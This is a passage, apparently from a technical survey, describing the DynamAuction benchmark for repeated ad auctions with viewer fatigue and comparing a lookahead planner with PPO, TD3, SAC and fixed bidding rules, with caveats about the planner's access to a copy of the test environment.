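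In DynamAuction, which Patard and colleagues built, the value of an impression depends on the bidder's earlier wins. In its main test, a single bidder enters an average of 48 second-price auctions to show advertisements to one person, and the campaign ends at a random time. The highest rival bid is drawn afresh in each auction. Showing the advertisement again too soon makes the person less receptive. One time unit after a first win, the next impression is worth 67 per cent of what it would otherwise be, and after three time units, 96 per cent. Wins in quick succession also lower the value of all later impressions in the campaign. The bidder sees how receptive the person currently is but not the full list of earlier wins, and customer actions such as purchases arrive after a delay.

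The best method plans ahead before every sale. It simulates a limited stretch of the campaign 60 times for each of several bids, then submits the bid with the highest average profit. All the bids face the same simulated rivals and customers, another use of common random numbers. The table gives the average profit over 1,000 test campaigns, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Profit per campaign |
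|---|---|
| Planning 35 time units ahead | 4.33 ± 0.28 |
| Bidding 40 per cent of the impression's estimated value | 3.68 ± 0.23 |
| PPO | 2.97 ± 0.18 |
| Bidding the impression's full expected value | 2.82 ± 0.16 |
| TD3 (an actor-critic method) | 2.01 ± 0.12 |
| Always bidding 0.11 | 1.03 ± 0.10 |
| SAC | 0.71 ± 0.12 |

Planning only 10 time units ahead earned 3.94. The bidder that always bid an impression's full expected value was the only one given the campaign's end time. It still earned less than one that bid 40 per cent of an estimate, because it ignored how each win affected later ones.

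Patard and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning method three times. PPO's results varied widely between runs, and one TD3 run learned never to bid. SAC, the method that came close to the best responses in the small auctions of Thoma, Curry and colleagues, won many more sales than the full-value bidder but earned far less.

The comparison favours planning, because the planner simulates the future with a copy of the test environment, including the past wins that the bidder cannot see. The reinforcement learning methods had to learn the effects of a win from their rewards. A real advertiser would first have to estimate how people respond to repeated advertisements, and a planner using a poor estimate could lose much of its lead.
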